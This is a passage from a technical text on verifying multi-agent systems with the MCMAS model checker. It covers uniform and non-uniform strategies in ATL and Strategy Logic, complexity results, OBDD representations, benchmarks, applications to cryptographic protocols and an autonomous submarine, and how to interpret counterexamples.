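The path operators of CTL are the extreme cases of ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩. If Γ contains all agents, including the environment, nobody is left to interfere, so choosing a strategy amounts to choosing a run. This corresponds to "for some path", and EX φ means the same as ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X φ, assuming that agents may base their choices on the whole global state. If Γ is empty, there is no strategy to choose, so the result has to come about on every run, as with A.

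### A safe with a hidden code

Suppose a safe has a code that is either 0 or 1, and an agent called Opener wants to open it. The safe is the environment, and its local state consists of the code and whether the door is open. Opener sees the door but not the code. While the door is closed, Opener dials 0 or 1 at each step. The right digit opens the door and the wrong one has no effect. The system can start with either code, so there are two initial states, closed-0 and closed-1, and Opener has the same local state in both.

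The formula ⟨⟨Opener⟩⟩X open is true in both closed-0 and closed-1 if a strategy may prescribe different actions in these two states, because Opener can dial 0 in the first and 1 in the second. But Opener could not follow such a strategy without seeing the code.

A uniform strategy prescribes the same action in all states that the agent cannot tell apart. While the door is closed, Opener's only uniform strategies are to dial 0 every time and to dial 1 every time. Each fails for one of the codes, so when both codes are possible, no uniform strategy is sure to open the safe, either at the next step or later.

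The definition that Lomuscio and colleagues use for MCMAS maps each local state to a set of permitted actions instead of a single one. When the door is closed, this set can contain both digits, so Opener may take one in closed-0 and the other in closed-1. They call this an element of "guessing" that is not useful for reasoning about abilities. The term is not quite accurate, since a real guess would sometimes be wrong.

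Even with uniform strategies, it matters which states the strategy has to work from. If the code is in fact 0, always dialling 0 works. Opener then has the objective ability to open the safe, because one of its uniform strategies succeeds from the actual state. Subjective ability requires a uniform strategy that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible, and Opener has none. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, place these notions in a sequence of four, each of which implies the ones before it:

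| Level of ability | Requirement | Does Opener have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-uniform | some choice of actions works, even if the agent could not follow it | yes |
| Objective | a uniform strategy works from the actual state | yes |
| De dicto | the agent knows that there is such a strategy | yes |
| De re, or subjective | there is a uniform strategy that the agent knows will work | no |

Opener has the de dicto ability because, in each state it considers possible, one of the two digits opens the safe. The formula K_Opener ⟨⟨Opener⟩⟩X open can therefore be true when Opener knows that some digit will work but doesn't know which one. Jamroga and Penczek describe a separate logic, Constructive Strategic Logic, with special knowledge operators for the de re case.

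Memory can change the result. If Opener's local state also includes the last digit it dialled, Opener can dial 0 first and, if the door stays closed, dial 1. This strategy is uniform and opens the safe within two steps whatever the code, so Opener now has the subjective ability to open it eventually. For agents that remember everything, Goranko (2024) defines a uniform strategy as one that prescribes the same actions after any two histories the agent cannot tell apart.

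A group's joint strategy does not pool its members' information. Suppose a second agent, Watcher, can see the code but cannot touch the dial. Opener and Watcher then have distributed knowledge of the code. But if Watcher has no way to signal, they still have no uniform joint strategy that works for both codes, because Opener's actions can depend only on what Opener sees. If Watcher can raise a flag that Opener sees, they can use a strategy in which Watcher raises the flag when the code is 1, and Opener dials 1 if the flag is up and 0 otherwise.

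Jamroga and Penczek list several ways in which a group might know that a strategy works. It might be common knowledge, distributed knowledge or just something that everyone knows. The strategy might also come from a leader, or from outsiders, as in their example of a company that cannot tell which phase the market is in. One of its two consultants recognises only the last phase, and the other only the first. In the middle phase neither can recommend a plan alone, but together they can identify the phase and tell the company what to do.

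### What a result from MCMAS means

MCMAS checks non-uniform strategies unless the user starts it with the option `-uniform`. In the safe example, it therefore finds by default that Opener can open the door. If Opener is a burglar, this is a false alarm. The mistake is more serious if Opener is a rescue robot, or a controller that has to shut a valve without seeing which of two pipes is leaking, because an engineer might conclude that the robot or controller can do its job when it cannot.

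A default result of "false" is more reliable. The strategies that MCMAS checks by default include every uniform strategy, so if none of them works, no uniform strategy does. Jamroga and Penczek report that for agents who see the whole global state, memory makes no difference to the truth of an ATL formula. So if MCMAS finds by default that a burglar cannot open a safe, a burglar who remembers everything cannot open it either. This reasoning applies to formulas with a single ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ at the front. If such a formula is negated, "true" becomes the more reliable result.

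With the option `-uniform`, MCMAS considers versions of the model in which agents always choose the same action in the same local state. Lomuscio and colleagues count a formula as true if at least one such version satisfies it at all initial states. For the safe with two possible codes, Opener always dials 0 in one version and always dials 1 in the other. Neither version satisfies ⟨⟨Opener⟩⟩X open in both initial states, so the formula is false, which is the correct result.

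This matches subjective ability only if the initial states include every state the agent considers possible. Suppose the code is always 0 at the start but may change later without Opener noticing. Opener cannot tell the initial state from a later one with code 1, so it lacks the subjective ability to open the safe. The formula is still true under `-uniform`, because dialling 0 works from the only initial state.

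Negated formulas can also mislead. If the code is always 0, the version in which Opener dials 0 satisfies ⟨⟨Opener⟩⟩X open, and the version in which it dials 1 satisfies the negation. Taken literally, the definition makes both formulas true. To establish that an agent cannot do something, it is safer to check whether the positive formula is false.

### Reading a strategy off a witness

When a formula with ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ is true, MCMAS can often return a witness, which contains the actions that Γ takes in order to succeed. Lomuscio and colleagues use the story of Tian Ji, a general who races horses against his king. Each man has a fast, a medium and a slow horse and runs each of them once, in three races. At every speed the king's horse is better, so the general loses all three races if he follows the rules and matches like with like. But the king always runs his horses from fastest to slowest, and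 Tian Ji knows this. The formula ⟨⟨TianJi⟩⟩F win is true in a model where the general may run his horses in any order, and the witness shows how he wins 2 to 1:

| Race | King's horse | Tian Ji's horse | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast | slow | king |
| 2 | medium | fast | Tian Ji |
| 3 | slow | medium | Tian Ji |

Tian Ji could run his horses in six orders, and only this one wins. He can follow the strategy because the king's order is fixed in the model.

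If the king instead secretly chose an order before the first race, the formula would still be true under the default setting, because each order has a reply that wins 2 to 1, but the general would not know which reply to use. If the king chose each horse only at the moment of the race, the formula would be false even under the default setting, because the general's choice would have to work against any horse the king might send out. The default setting handles simultaneous choices correctly, but it can give a wrong result when an earlier choice is stored in the state and hidden from the agent.

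### Goals that combine several temporal operators

ATL requires a ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ directly before every temporal operator. ATL\* drops this restriction, so a single strategy can have a goal that combines several temporal operators. For example, ⟨⟨P⟩⟩G(waiting → F ¬waiting) means that process P has a strategy that ensures it never waits forever.

An agent may need memory to reach such goals even if it sees the whole state. Suppose a lamp is on, and the goal is to leave it on for one more step and then switch it off, which in ATL\* is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(X on ∧ XX ¬on). An agent without memory has to do the same thing whenever the lamp is on, so it either switches the lamp off at once or leaves it on forever. An agent that remembers the previous step can reach the goal.

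Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), both at Imperial, presented the first model checker made specifically for full ATL\* in *ATL\*AS*. Their tool reads a subset of ISPL and turns the question of whether Γ can reach a goal into a parity game, in which two players move a token around a graph forever. Every position has a number, and the winner depends on whether the lowest number that comes up infinitely often is even or odd.

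To begin the translation, the tool converts the temporal part of the formula into an automaton. The automaton changes state as a run unfolds, and the numbers on the states it visits encode whether the run satisfies the goal. The tool then combines the automaton with the model of the agents. At each turn, the first player chooses actions for everyone in Γ, and the second player, who sees this choice, chooses actions for everyone else. The model and the automaton then both move one step. The first player has a winning strategy from exactly those states in which Γ can reach the goal.

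No other tool was dedicated to ATL\*, so Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared theirs with MCMAS-SL[1G], a version of MCMAS for a richer logic. The task was to check that each of several processes sharing a resource can avoid waiting forever.

| Processes | States | ATL\*AS | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.94 s | 0.15 s |
| 4 | 49 | 3.17 s | 234 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21.4 s | 60,851 s |

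On a tiny model with six processes and 257 states, ATL\*AS is about 2,800 times faster than the older tool, which takes almost 17 hours. Part of the gain comes from a simpler logic and part from newer methods for building automata and solving games.

ATL\*AS can also check finite runs, where the system stops after a fixed number of steps, and this is often several orders of magnitude faster. On a model of agents that increase a counter, the tool handled more than three million states in under an hour and a half. Long formulas were a bigger obstacle than large models. When a formula had 19 nested "eventually" conditions, all the programs that build automata ran out of resources, although the model had only about a thousand states.

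These results assume that every agent sees the whole global state and remembers the entire run. In ATL\*AS, Opener can open the safe because it sees the code. The first assumption matters for the tool's main application, a simulated network with five servers, an attacker and two defenders who share a budget. Real defenders do not see everything the attacker does. To approximate this, the model gives each defender a level of suspicion about each server and permits stronger countermeasures only when suspicion is high enough. In the ten-step scenario, the defenders need a budget of 10 to 14 units to be able to secure a server, depending on how they turn evidence into suspicion. But their choice among the permitted actions can still depend on facts they have not observed. Defenders limited to their own observations might need more, so these budgets are best read as lower bounds.

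### Strategies with names

ATL and ATL\* can express that a strategy exists but cannot refer to it again. This is a problem for concepts such as Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no agent can gain by switching alone. Expressing it requires keeping the other agents' strategies fixed while one agent's strategy varies.

Strategy Logic therefore treats strategies as objects with names. In this logic, ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ means that there is a strategy *x* for which φ is true, xφ means that φ is true for every strategy *x*, and (a, x)φ means that φ is true when agent *a* follows *x*. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have the goals ψ₁ and ψ₂. Strategies *x* and *y* form an equilibrium if both of these formulas are true:

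- ⟨⟨z⟩⟩(1, z)(2, y)ψ₁ → (1, x)(2, y)ψ₁
- ⟨⟨z⟩⟩(1, x)(2, z)ψ₂ → (1, x)(2, y)ψ₂

The upper formula means that if agent 1 can reach its goal with some strategy *z* while agent 2 plays *y*, then agent 1 also reaches it with *x*. The lower formula is the same condition for agent 2. Putting ⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟨⟨y⟩⟩ in front of their conjunction expresses that an equilibrium exists.

Krishnendu Chatterjee, Henzinger and Nir Piterman proposed the original version of the logic. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011) generalised it in *Reasoning About Strategies* and proved that model checking remains decidable. For agents with full information and perfect recall, however, the complexity is non-elementary, as it is for checking knowledge with perfect recall.

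*MCMAS-SLK* (Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2014) extended MCMAS to Strategy Logic with knowledge (SLK). The tool considers only uniform strategies without memory, partly because the problem would otherwise be undecidable. MCMAS computes the set of states in which a formula is true, whereas MCMAS-SLK computes pairs, each consisting of a state and a choice of strategy for every variable in the formula. This makes checking slow even for familiar problems. For 17 dining cryptographers, the usual anonymity formula took 0.13 seconds to check once the reachable states were known, while a version that replaced "on all paths" with "for all strategies of all agents" took 768 seconds.

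Čermák and colleagues also used MCMAS-SLK to look for a fair way to divide a cake. The agents propose cuts, and the environment decides how to cut the cake and who gets which piece. The formula requires a strategy for the environment under which the agents have at least one Nash equilibrium and, in every equilibrium, each agent can get an equal share, rounded down to whole units. For two agents and a cake of two units, the tool verified the formula and produced a strategy for the environment. It failed with a cake of three units. That model had only 29 reachable states, but encoding the states and strategies took 105 Boolean variables, and the intermediate data structures grew to around a billion nodes.

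There are two main ways to reduce the computation needed. One is to restrict the logic, as MCMAS-SL[1G] does by limiting each block of strategy quantifiers to a single goal. The other is abstraction. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) replaces the model with a coarser one, in which a formula can be true, false or undetermined, and applies this method to a scheduler. The paper still describes the complexity of Strategy Logic as an obstacle to practical tools.

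### How hard the check is

An ATL formula can be checked efficiently when the agents see the whole state of the system. Jamroga and Penczek give a running time proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula. The algorithm works backwards from the goal and chooses the actions of the coalition Γ separately in each state.

This approach does not work for uniform strategies, because choosing an action in one state also fixes the action in every other state the agent cannot tell apart from it. In the worst case, an algorithm has to consider whole strategies. An agent with three actions in each of 20 local states has 3²⁰ uniform strategies, about 3.5 billion. *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies* describes an algorithm that searches through uniform strategies, skipping some, and notes that almost no earlier practical attempts existed.

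Jamroga and Penczek also outline why the problem is undecidable for agents with limited information and perfect recall. The proof translates any Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, into a system of three agents. Two cooperate to simulate the machine's steps, each keeping track of one side of its tape, while the third adds new symbols. The two can keep a certain fact true forever if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could check whether they can do this would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which is impossible. The proof needs a team of at least two, and for a single agent the problem is decidable, though it can take exponential time. It is also decidable for teams whose members can communicate without restriction.

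These results measure difficulty against the size of a model that lists every state and transition. In practice, people write more compact descriptions. An ISPL file, for example, describes variables, and *n* Boolean variables can produce 2ⁿ global states. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) measures difficulty against the length of such a description. The table combines its results with earlier ones. Except in the first and last rows, agents have limited information and follow uniform strategies without memory.

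| Logic | Model listed in full | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, agents see everything | P | EXP |
| ATL | P^NP | P^NEXP |
| ATL\* | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| SLK | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |
| ATL, limited information and perfect recall | undecidable | undecidable |

Each decidable problem in the table is complete for its class, which means that it is as hard as any other problem in the class. The classes are, roughly in order of difficulty:

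- P: problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- P^NP: problems solvable in polynomial time with instant answers to questions in NP. These are questions of the form "is there a solution?" where checking a proposed solution takes polynomial time.
- PSPACE: problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps in exponential time.
- EXP: problems solvable in exponential time.
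- P^NEXP: like P^NP, but with instant answers to questions in NEXP, where a proposed solution may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.
- AEXP(poly): problems solvable in exponential time by a procedure that may alternate a polynomial number of times between "there is a choice" and "for every choice". Strategy Logic needs this because its formulas can alternate between "some strategy" and "every strategy".

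The results for ATL and ATL\* on compact descriptions correct an earlier paper by Huang, Chen and Su, which had placed both problems in NEXP. Both halves of its argument contained errors. The proof that the problems are at least as hard as NEXP used a formula about a single step, and checking such formulas for objective ability is only PSPACE-complete. The proof that they are no harder than NEXP used a procedure that alternates between "some" and "every", which places them only in AEXP(poly). The corrected class, P^NEXP, contains NEXP and is probably larger.

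He and colleagues also found that, for objective ability, a formula about a single step is easier to check than one about a longer run, because only the action in the current state matters. For subjective ability, even the one-step problem is P^NEXP-complete, because the same choice has to work in all the states the agents consider possible, and there may be exponentially many.

The right-hand column of the table is more relevant to a user of MCMAS. The "P" for ordinary ATL is relative to the size of the model, which may already be exponentially larger than the file. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for any problem in the right-hand column, because P and EXP are known to be different. Better software can make larger systems practical to check, but it cannot make the worst case polynomial.

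These are worst cases, and many real models are far more regular. It makes sense to run the default check first, because it takes the least computation and a result of "false" is conclusive for a simple ability formula. If the result is "true" and the agents lack some information, the next step is to repeat the check with `-uniform`. Using as few variables as possible to store an agent's memory also helps, because each additional local state multiplies the number of uniform strategies.

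The table also suggests a possible improvement to MCMAS, an efficient version for ATL\*. ATL\* seems harder than ATL when models are listed in full, which may be one reason the tool supports only ATL for agents with limited information. With compact descriptions, both logics are in the same complexity class. He and colleagues proved this for an abstract format based on Boolean formulas, but left open whether the result carries over to ISPL and could lead to such a version.

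## Running the check and reading the answer

MCMAS runs from the command line. It reads an ISPL file and prints TRUE or FALSE for every formula, followed by the running time, the memory used and the number of reachable states. It evaluates each formula by computing the set of states where the formula is true and checking whether this set contains every initial state.

### From reachable states to a verdict

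The program finds the reachable states by following every possible step from the initial states. It then works through each formula from the inside out. For K_Sender K_Receiver bit0, it finds the states in which bit0 is true, then those in which Receiver knows this, then those in which Sender knows that Receiver knows it. It handles "not" by taking the complement of a set and "or" by merging two sets.

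To evaluate K_i φ, the algorithm that Lomuscio and colleagues describe looks for ignorance:

1. Take all reachable states in which φ is false.
2. Add every reachable state that agent *i* cannot tell apart from one of these.
3. The remaining reachable states are those in which K_i φ is true.

An example from Jamroga and Penczek is small enough to check by hand. Two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a circular track with three positions, 0, 1 and 2. Robot 1 perceives only the colour of the floor, which is the same at 0 and 2. Robot 2 perceives only its texture, which is the same at 0 and 1. The fact pos1 is true when the carriage is at position 1, and pos0 and pos2 are defined in the same way.

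| Formula | Operand false at | After adding indistinguishable states | Formula true at |
|---|---|---|---|
| K₁ ¬pos1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 2 |
| K₂ K₁ ¬pos1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| D_{1,2} pos0 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 0 |
| C_{1,2} ¬pos1 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 | nowhere |

At position 0, Robot 1 knows that the carriage is not at 1. Robot 2 does not know that Robot 1 knows this, because as far as Robot 2 can tell, the carriage might be at 1. For distributed knowledge, the algorithm adds a state only if neither robot can tell it apart from a state the algorithm already has, and here there are no such states to add.

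Computing common knowledge takes several rounds. The algorithm starts with a set containing position 1, where ¬pos1 is false. It adds position 0, which Robot 2 confuses with 1, and then position 2, which Robot 1 confuses with 0. Another round adds nothing, so the set has reached a fixed point. The algorithm always reaches one because the set only grows and there are finitely many states.

The strategic operators also use fixed points, but they need a different basic step. Given a target set of states, the algorithm finds every state from which the group Γ can force the system into the target at the next step. In each state, it discards any joint action of Γ that could lead outside the target for some choice of actions by the other agents. The state qualifies if at least one joint action remains.

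Suppose each robot either pushes or waits. If both do the same, the carriage stays where it is. If only Robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 0, and if only Robot 2 pushes, it moves the other way.

To evaluate ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1, the algorithm starts with positions 0 and 2 and removes any position from which Robot 1 cannot force the carriage to stay within the set. At 0, Robot 1 can wait, so the carriage stays or moves to 2. At 2 it can push, so the carriage stays or moves to 0. There is nothing to remove, and the formula is true at both positions. But Robot 1 has to act differently at 0 and 2, which look the same to it, so it has no uniform strategy for this. (By default, `-uniform` restricts the choices of all agents, including opponents. According to SAIL's manual, the option `-ufgroup` limits the restriction to a chosen group, which is what this question needs.)

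For "until" and "eventually", the set grows instead of shrinking. To evaluate ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F pos1, the algorithm starts with position 1 and adds any position from which Robot 1 can force the carriage into the set. From position 0, Robot 1 would have to push, but the carriage does not move if Robot 2 pushes too. Robot 1 cannot force the move from position 2 either, so the formula is true only at position 1. For the two robots together, the same computation adds positions 0 and 2 in the first round.

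### Storing sets of states as diagrams

MCMAS describes each state by the values of Boolean variables. It stores a set of states as a formula that is true of exactly those states, because a list of them would soon fill the computer's memory. It represents each formula as an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD).

Lomuscio and colleagues give the example ¬x₁ ∨ (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃), which is true for five of the eight combinations of values. A full decision tree for it tests x₁, then x₂, then x₃ on every branch, and has 15 nodes, including the eight results at the bottom. But if x₁ is false, the formula is true whatever the other values are, and if x₁ and x₂ are both true, it is false whatever x₃ is. So x₃ matters only when x₁ is true and x₂ is false. Skipping the unnecessary tests and merging identical parts leaves five nodes, one for each variable and one for each of the results "true" and "false".

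Once we fix the order of the variables, two formulas that are true for the same combinations of variable values have the same reduced diagram. To detect a fixed point, the program therefore only has to compare the diagrams before and after a round. For the knowledge step, MCMAS must find the states that agent *i* cannot tell apart from those in a set. It removes from the set's diagram all variables outside *i*'s local state, then keeps only the reachable states that match what is left.

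The order of the variables can greatly affect the size of the diagram. For example, the diagram for a formula that is true when two ten-bit numbers are equal has 32 nodes if each digit of one number comes right before the corresponding digit of the other. If all the digits of one number come first, the diagram has 3,071 nodes, because it has to branch into all 1,024 possible values of that number before it gets to the other. This problem is very common in model checking, because the description of a step relates the current value of each variable to its next value. The default order in MCMAS therefore puts these two next to each other.

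MCMAS offers four initial variable orders and can rearrange the variables during the computation, but the best order is hard to predict. In one of the 2015 experiments, checking a version of the Tian Ji horse race with 35 horses took 525 seconds with the third order and about 2,450 with the first. With 40 horses, the check did not finish within 24 hours with the third order but took 224 seconds with the first. Lomuscio and colleagues attribute the faster result for the larger race to its more regular structure.

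OBDDs do not eliminate the state explosion. Some formulas have no small diagram under any variable order, and intermediate results can be much larger than the final one. In the same experiments, MCMAS checked a temporal formula for 250 dining cryptographers, with 2,253 Boolean variables, in 51 minutes. A card game with 14 cards needed only 129 variables but took almost five hours, and with 16 cards MCMAS hit the time limit.

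The same experiments include the hundred prisoners puzzle. Each day a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light, which the prisoner can switch on or off. The prisoners all go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited the room, but a wrong announcement means they all die. MCMAS confirmed a known solution in under half a second for five prisoners and in about two minutes for 15. For 25 prisoners, the largest case in the published results, it took between 1.7 and 2.4 hours, depending on the variable order.

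### The 2015 benchmarks and other tools

Lomuscio and colleagues also compared MCMAS with MCK and MCTK, two other checkers for knowledge. Each tool checked the anonymity formula for the dining cryptographers, with a limit of 24 hours per run:

| Cryptographers | MCMAS | MCK | MCTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 s | 74.7 s | 0.13 s |
| 20 | 0.67 s | 47,937 s | 34.8 s |
| 30 | 1.48 s | timeout | 2.95 s |
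| 40 | 5.05 s | timeout | 20.8 s |
| 50 | 13.4 s | timeout | 72.4 s |
| 60 | 14.2 s | timeout | timeout |

With 20 cryptographers, MCMAS took less than a second and MCK more than 13 hours. MCTK took between 1.4 and 5.4 times as long as MCMAS in every row where it finished, except the one with 20 cryptographers. The gap was largest there, but that result is an outlier, since MCTK was much faster with 30 cryptographers.

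The developers of MCMAS ran these tests, and people usually know best how to make their own tool perform well. They tried to make the comparison fair by adapting the models so that all three tools explored the same states. They also say their other experiments gave consistent results, but the published comparison with MCK and MCTK covers only this protocol.

MCMAS was faster than NuSMV, a widely used checker for temporal logic, in some tests and slower in others. On a formula without knowledge operators, NuSMV was faster for 150 cryptographers (397 seconds against 1,916) but slower for 200 (2,560 against 841). In the card game with ten cards, MCMAS took 8 seconds and NuSMV at least 508. Lomuscio and colleagues conclude only that the two are broadly comparable, and expect NuSMV to be faster on some other models. They also tested MCMAS alone on the muddy children puzzle, which took 13 to 17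 minutes with 120 children.

All these figures are for 2015 software and hardware. In 2016, Cimatti, Gario and Tonetta's *A Lazy Approach to Temporal Epistemic Logic Model Checking* proposed another way to check what an observer can infer about a changing system, with applications in security and fault diagnosis. For checking strategies, the 2025 tool ATL\*AS is much faster than one MCMAS extension, but it assumes that every agent sees the whole state.

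### When the model is too large

One way to handle a large model is bounded model checking, which examines only runs up to a certain length. The checker translates the question of whether a short run violates the specification into a long formula of ordinary propositional logic. It then passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for variable values that make the formula true. VerICS, another model checker for the logic of knowledge, works this way. Lomuscio and colleagues report that in several comparisons between VerICS and MCMAS, each method had advantages on different problems.

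Bounded checking is better at finding errors than at ruling them out. The checker can refute a claim that an agent knows φ by finding one reachable state in which the agent's local state is the same and φ is false. To confirm the claim, it has to consider every reachable state with that local state, including those that take many steps to reach. *From bounded to unbounded model checking for temporal epistemic logic*, by Kacprzak, Lomuscio and Penczek, analyses some limitations of the bounded method.

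Abstraction shrinks the model by merging states that differ only in details that should not matter. A common approach is to build a smaller model that still allows everything the original allows and gives agents no new ability to tell states apart. If an agent always knows a basic fact in such a model, it also always knows it in the original, but a failure to know the fact in the smaller model may only be a result of the merging.

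### Protocols, contracts and a submarine

Researchers have written compilers that generate ISPL for systems too large to describe by hand, so that MCMAS can check them. *Automatic Verification of Temporal-Epistemic Properties of Cryptographic Protocols*, by Boureanu, Cohen and Lomuscio, presents the compiler for security protocols mentioned earlier, which reads descriptions written in the language CAPSL. The compiler models each party's role in a session as an agent and the intruder as the environment. The intruder can intercept, replay and compose messages but needs the right key to decrypt them. If Alice takes part in several sessions at once, several agents represent her, so one of the compiler's translations treats what she knows as the distributed knowledge of these agents.

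They tested ten protocols with up to three agents in each role. In five protocols based on ISO standards, they found no attack when the intruder could not break keys. When the intruder could break keys, one to four of each protocol's basic security goals failed. In each of the other five protocols, one or two goals failed. Checking a single ISPL file took 1 to 10 seconds on average, and the longest search through all the files for a protocol took under three minutes. A protocol with no attack in these tests might still have one in a larger scenario. For most classes of protocols, checking secrecy with an unlimited number of participants is undecidable, although Boureanu and colleagues note that attacks usually show up in small scenarios.

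Goals about knowledge gave additional information. In the Needham-Schroeder public key protocol, Alice sends Bob a random number encrypted with his public key, and he proves his identity by sending it back. Boureanu and colleagues checked whether Bob ends up knowing that Alice has this number, and whether Alice knows that Bob knows this. Both goals were true unless the intruder already had the private key of someone the others trusted, in which case both were false. In one of the ISO protocols, the goal with one level of knowledge was true but the goal with two levels was false.

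In *Towards verifying contract regulated service composition*, Lomuscio, Qu and Solanki compiled descriptions of web services and their contracts from WS-BPEL, an industrial language for combining services, into ISPL. Checks on the procurement contract mentioned earlier took a few seconds, and related models with up to 10¹² states caused no difficulty, according to the 2015 paper.

The most ambitious of these applications concerns Autosub6000, an unmanned submarine that surveys the seabed at depths of several thousand metres. It sometimes travels under ice, where it cannot contact its ship or be rescued. In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle* (2011), Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues reduced an engineering model of about 15,000 lines to discrete states and compiled it into 27 agents, including the vehicle's control units, its surroundings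 and a human observer on the ship.

A second compiler then added 13 faults that the researchers had chosen with the vehicle's engineers, such as low battery power or a failure to get around an obstacle. For each fault, it created an extra agent that determines when the fault occurs, and it changed the affected part of the model to misbehave at those times. The resulting model had about 47 billion reachable states, out of 6.2 × 10²⁷ possible states. MCMAS checked 85 formulas on it in just under two hours, using about 203 megabytes of memory.

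MCMAS found that if battery power has run low and the vehicle does not look faulty from outside, the vehicle eventually enters a state that ends the mission. Another formula, also true, describes what the mission control unit knows in that state. The unit knows that at least one of five faults has occurred (low power or one of four failures in obstacle avoidance), but it does not know that any specific one has occurred. Ezekiel and colleagues treat this result as evidence that the vehicle can diagnose its problems, but it also shows a limit of the diagnosis. If low power and a blocked path called for different responses, mission control could not choose between them from what it knows in this state.

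Other formulas, which were also true, described how information moves through the vehicle. When the echosounder knows that there is an object ahead, the unit that steers around obstacles eventually knows either that the object is there or that the vehicle has reached its limits for altitude and distance from the ice. The timer and the other units involved also get this information. The checks found some bugs, but these were oversights in the model, which the researchers corrected. In *A methodology for automatic diagnosability analysis*, Ezekiel and Lomuscio automated part of this work with a program that reports which faults the agents in a system can diagnose.

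### Reading a counterexample

A counterexample to a claim about time is a run of the system. For a claim about knowledge, this is not enough, because an agent's ignorance depends on situations other than the one it is in. Take the formula AG(recbit → K_Sender recbit) in the bit transmission protocol, where recbit means that Receiver has the bit. MCMAS reports that the formula is false and, with the option `-c`, produces a counterexample with two parts:

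- a step in time from start-0 to got-0, in which the bit arrives
- a link labelled "Sender" from got-0 to start-0, where Receiver has nothing

The graphical interface shows steps in time as black arrows and links for knowledge as red arrows. The red arrow here means that Sender's local state is the same in both states, so Sender does not know that the bit has arrived. It does not mean that the bit gets lost again.

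When we read such a counterexample, we should look at what differs between the two states joined by the red arrow and ask whether the real agent could be in either one without noticing the difference. If so, the ignorance is real, and the protocol may need another message. If the real agent would notice, the modeller has left something out of its local state. The state at the far end might also never occur in the real system, in which case the model allows a state it should not. The red arrow does not show how the system reaches that state. To find out, we can add a formula that is true only if the state never occurs, and MCMAS will return a run that leads there.

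Violations of secrecy are harder to read. If AG ¬K_e bit0 is false, there is a run after which the eavesdropper knows that the bit is 0, and this run is the attack. The eavesdropper knows this because the bit is 0 in every reachable state where the eavesdropper has the same local state. No single state shows this, so the user has to work out which observation ruled out the alternatives. The option `-s`, which lets the user step through the model one action at a time, can help.

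MCMAS cannot explain every result. It gives counterexamples mainly for false formulas about all paths, and witnesses for true formulas about at least one path. If a formula mixes the two, the explanation may stop at a state where the inner part is true or false without showing why. For strategic formulas, witnesses and counterexamples ignore fairness conditions, because including them would take far more computation and produce output that is hard to display.

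### Verdicts that mislead

A verdict can be correct for the model and still mislead the user because the model contains a mistake. The number of reachable states is a useful first clue. If we expect thousands and MCMAS reports 12, something in the file probably prevents the system from moving. The following checks cover common mistakes:

| Mistake | Typical symptom | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
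| Deadlock | "eventually" formulas are true although the system has stopped | run with `-k` |
| Integer overflow | a counter jumps to an unexpected value | run with `-a` |
| Missing fairness condition | an "eventually" formula is false, and the counterexample repeats an unrealistic loop forever | add the condition and run again |
| Impossible fairness condition | every formula about all paths is true | check EG(p ∨ ¬p), which should be true |
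| Condition that never arises | AG(p → φ) is true whatever φ is | check AG ¬p, which should be false |
| Too few initial states | an agent knows a hidden fact from the start | check ¬K_i φ, which should be true |

A deadlock is a state with no next state, for example because the `Protocol` section gives an agent no action there. The algorithms assume that deadlocks never occur. To evaluate AF printed, MCMAS looks for infinite paths on which the job never prints. If the printer deadlocks before the job prints, no infinite path starts from that state, so MCMAS evaluates the formula as true there even though the job will never print. With `-k`, MCMAS searches for deadlocks, and adding `-c` produces a run that leads to one.

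An overflow occurs when a calculation takes an integer variable outside its declared range. MCMAS then replaces the result with a value inside the range. If a variable for failed attempts has the range 0 to 4, the model can never record a fifth. The formula for "there are never more than four failed attempts" is therefore true in the model, even if the real system keeps trying. The option `-a` checks for overflows, and `-c` again adds a run that shows how one happens.

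A missing fairness condition is easy to recognise from the counterexample, as with the channel that blocks every message forever. A fairness condition that no run can satisfy is harder to notice, because no runs are left to consider and any claim about all of them is true. When fairness conditions are set, MCMAS also ignores states from which no fair run starts when it evaluates knowledge, so a condition that is too strict can make agents appear to know more than they do. The formula EG(p ∨ ¬p), for any basic fact p, detects the case where no run is fair, since it is true only if at least one fair run starts from each initial state.

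A formula with a condition is true if the condition never arises. For example, the claim that the submarine ends its mission after a power failure would be true in a model where the power never fails. To test whether a condition p can arise, it is safer to check AG ¬p than EF p. If AG ¬p is false, the counterexample shows a run in which p arises. EF p can give a false alarm when there are several initial states, because it must hold in all of them. In the bit transmission protocol, EF(recack ∧ bit0) is false because the bit can be 1, although the condition does arise when the bit is 0.

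Knowledge can also be trivial because of the initial states. If the `InitStates` section allows only 0 as the value of Sender's bit, the bit is 0 in every reachable state, and Receiver knows it before any message arrives. Every formula expressing that Receiver eventually knows the bit is then true, but only because the modeller fixed the bit's value. Checking that Receiver does *not* know the bit at the start exposes the mistake.

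## Replacing the program with a neural network

MCMAS works on systems that have finitely many states and whose agents follow rules that somebody has written down. A system with an agent controlled by a neural network usually meets neither condition.

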